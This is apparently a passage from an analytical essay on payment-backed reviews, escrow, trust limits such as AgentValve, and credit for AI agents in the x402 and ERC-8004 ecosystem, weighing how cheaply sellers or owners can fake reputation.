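Very few reviews come with proof of payment. On Base, 669 reviews, about 0.5%, named an x402 payment, and in 668 of those the money went into one escrow contract that Virtuals runs for jobs between agents. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever made the kind of stablecoin payment that x402 uses. The rest can't have been x402 customers, though they may have used a free service or paid another way.

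Requiring proof of payment would remove most of the existing reviews and make new fakes more expensive. But a seller can still buy from itself and get its money back. Ling and colleagues found that 54% of the money paid through x402 on Base moved in closed loops, and all of those payments would have counted as proof. They detect the loops by looking for money that returns to the account that funded the buyers, since honest traders have no reason to send it back there. They can't follow money that returns by a route the blockchain doesn't show.

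If an escrow platform keeps 5% of each job, faking a $10 sale costs 50 cents, nearly 200 times as much as the cheapest fake review. Faking $1,000 of sales costs $50, which is still worthwhile for a seller that expects to steal more than $50. If reviews count in proportion to the money paid, a bigger reputation costs more to fake.

A completed escrow job does not prove the work was good, because under ERC-8183 a seller posing as its own client can also act as evaluator and approve its own work. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on chain credit* describes the first live version of ERC-8183, which connects to the ERC-8004 registries and sends disputes to UMA's voters. Disputes may help real customers, but a seller posing as its own client will never open one.

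Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, try to limit the damage without identifying fakes at all. Each agent sets a dollar limit on how far it trusts each of the others, and a payment goes through only if unused limits connect the buyer to the seller. Suppose a buyer trusts a second agent for $20, and the second agent trusts the seller for $10. The buyer can then pay the seller up to $10:

1. The payment ties up $10 of both limits until the buyer gives feedback.
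2. If the feedback is good, the limits become available again, and the buyer now trusts the seller directly for another $10.
3. If it is neutral, or the buyer says nothing in time, the limits become available again and nothing else changes.
4. If it is bad, that $10 of both limits is gone for good.

Honest buyers can never lose more in total than the credit limits that honest agents have given to dishonest ones, even if a dishonest seller creates thousands of accounts that give each other millions in credit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, losses stayed within that bound.

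A new seller can pay one of a few starting agents a non-refundable fee for a trust limit of the same amount, so a $10 fee buys the chance to steal at most $10. This is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, scaled to the risk. But a seller with $1,000 of well-reviewed sales to honest buyers could have earned $1,000 of trust to abuse before leaving. Somebody also has to choose the starting agents, and the system assumes they are honest. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, which is 13% to 66% of an average x402 purchase, although a cheaper blockchain would presumably cost less.

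### Who lends to agents

A trust limit is much like a credit limit. Several companies now offer agents what they call credit, but most of it depends on the owner or on collateral.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) describes companies that keep the money in their own treasury and give agents permission to spend it through virtual cards, stablecoins or bank transfers. If an agent pays by card, the issuer is lending to the company. The agent's record matters only to its owner, who might raise its limit after a good month.

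Lending against collateral doesn't require a track record. Floe's customer guide, *Agent Operators*, describes loans of up to 95% of a deposit in the stablecoin USDC. Floe's software draws on the loan automatically to pay x402 sellers. An agent that deposits $100 in USDC can borrow $95 in USDC, which is close to having a prepaid balance and doesn't help an agent that has no money to deposit.

Some lenders assess the agent itself. Bank of Bots scores agents on payment volume, the variety of their trading partners, account age and repayment of earlier loans, according to its announcement in FF News. ClawCredit reviews an agent's code before giving it a first credit line, then lets it build a credit history, according to Playbooks' *claw-credit*. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents stake their reputations, which would depend on similar records.

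Cheap identities weaken all of these signals. An owner can inflate payment volume by sending money in a loop among its own accounts, and those accounts can pose as trading partners. Accounts also age without any effort. A code review shows how an agent behaves now, but the owner can change the code after the loan. Repayment history is harder to fake because the borrower must pay interest, though perhaps not much. Suppose a lender starts with $1 loans at 5 cents of interest and raises the limit to $50 after ten repayments. An agent pays 50 cents in interest for the chance to disappear with $50, and an owner with 100 such agents could take $5,000. A lender that never lent a borrower more than the interest it had already collected from that borrower would be safe, but the agent would have to pay $50 in interest, in effect as dues, before it could borrow $50.

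A lender that knows who owns an agent can pursue the owner for unpaid debt and refuse credit to the owner's other agents, which supports Gong's emphasis on the owner.

It is unclear how much agents have borrowed. Natural, a start-up that provides payments and credit for agents, has arranged to borrow up to $100 million from the investment firm Upper90, according to FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments*. That is an ordinary loan to a company rather than to agents. *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, describes a failed attempt in February to borrow from a lending pool called Clawloan, which held $71 and had made no loans. An AI agent's blog is weak evidence, and lending to agents may have grown since then.

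### Do escrow and reputation compete?

Reputation can replace escrow when a buyer already knows the seller. Escrow was available for eBay auctions in the early 2000s, but buyers seldom used it. Friedman and Resnick attributed this to its transaction costs. For a $15 lot of postcards, it was easier to pay a little more to a seller with a good score. Similarly, an agent that has bought from the same data supplier 500 times has little reason to lock up money for the next purchase.

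Escrow can take the place of dues for a newcomer. A seller with no record can offer a file with a known hash at full price, because the buyer gets its money back if the file doesn't match the hash. Each completed job also leaves a record of a real payment, which most of the ERC-8004 reviews lack.

Reputation covers what escrow misses. Faults in a dataset may show up weeks after the escrow has paid the seller, when the buyer can no longer get a refund but can still leave a bad review. Reviews can also help traders choose an evaluator, whose judgment the contract can't check.

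Escrow doesn't reveal whether the buyer and seller are the same person, and an owner can escape bad reviews by taking a new name. Combining escrow with reviews is therefore only as reliable as the system that limits how many names an owner can have. Stricter limits also allow smaller deposits, because the more an agent would lose by giving up its name, the less collateral is needed to deter it from cheating.
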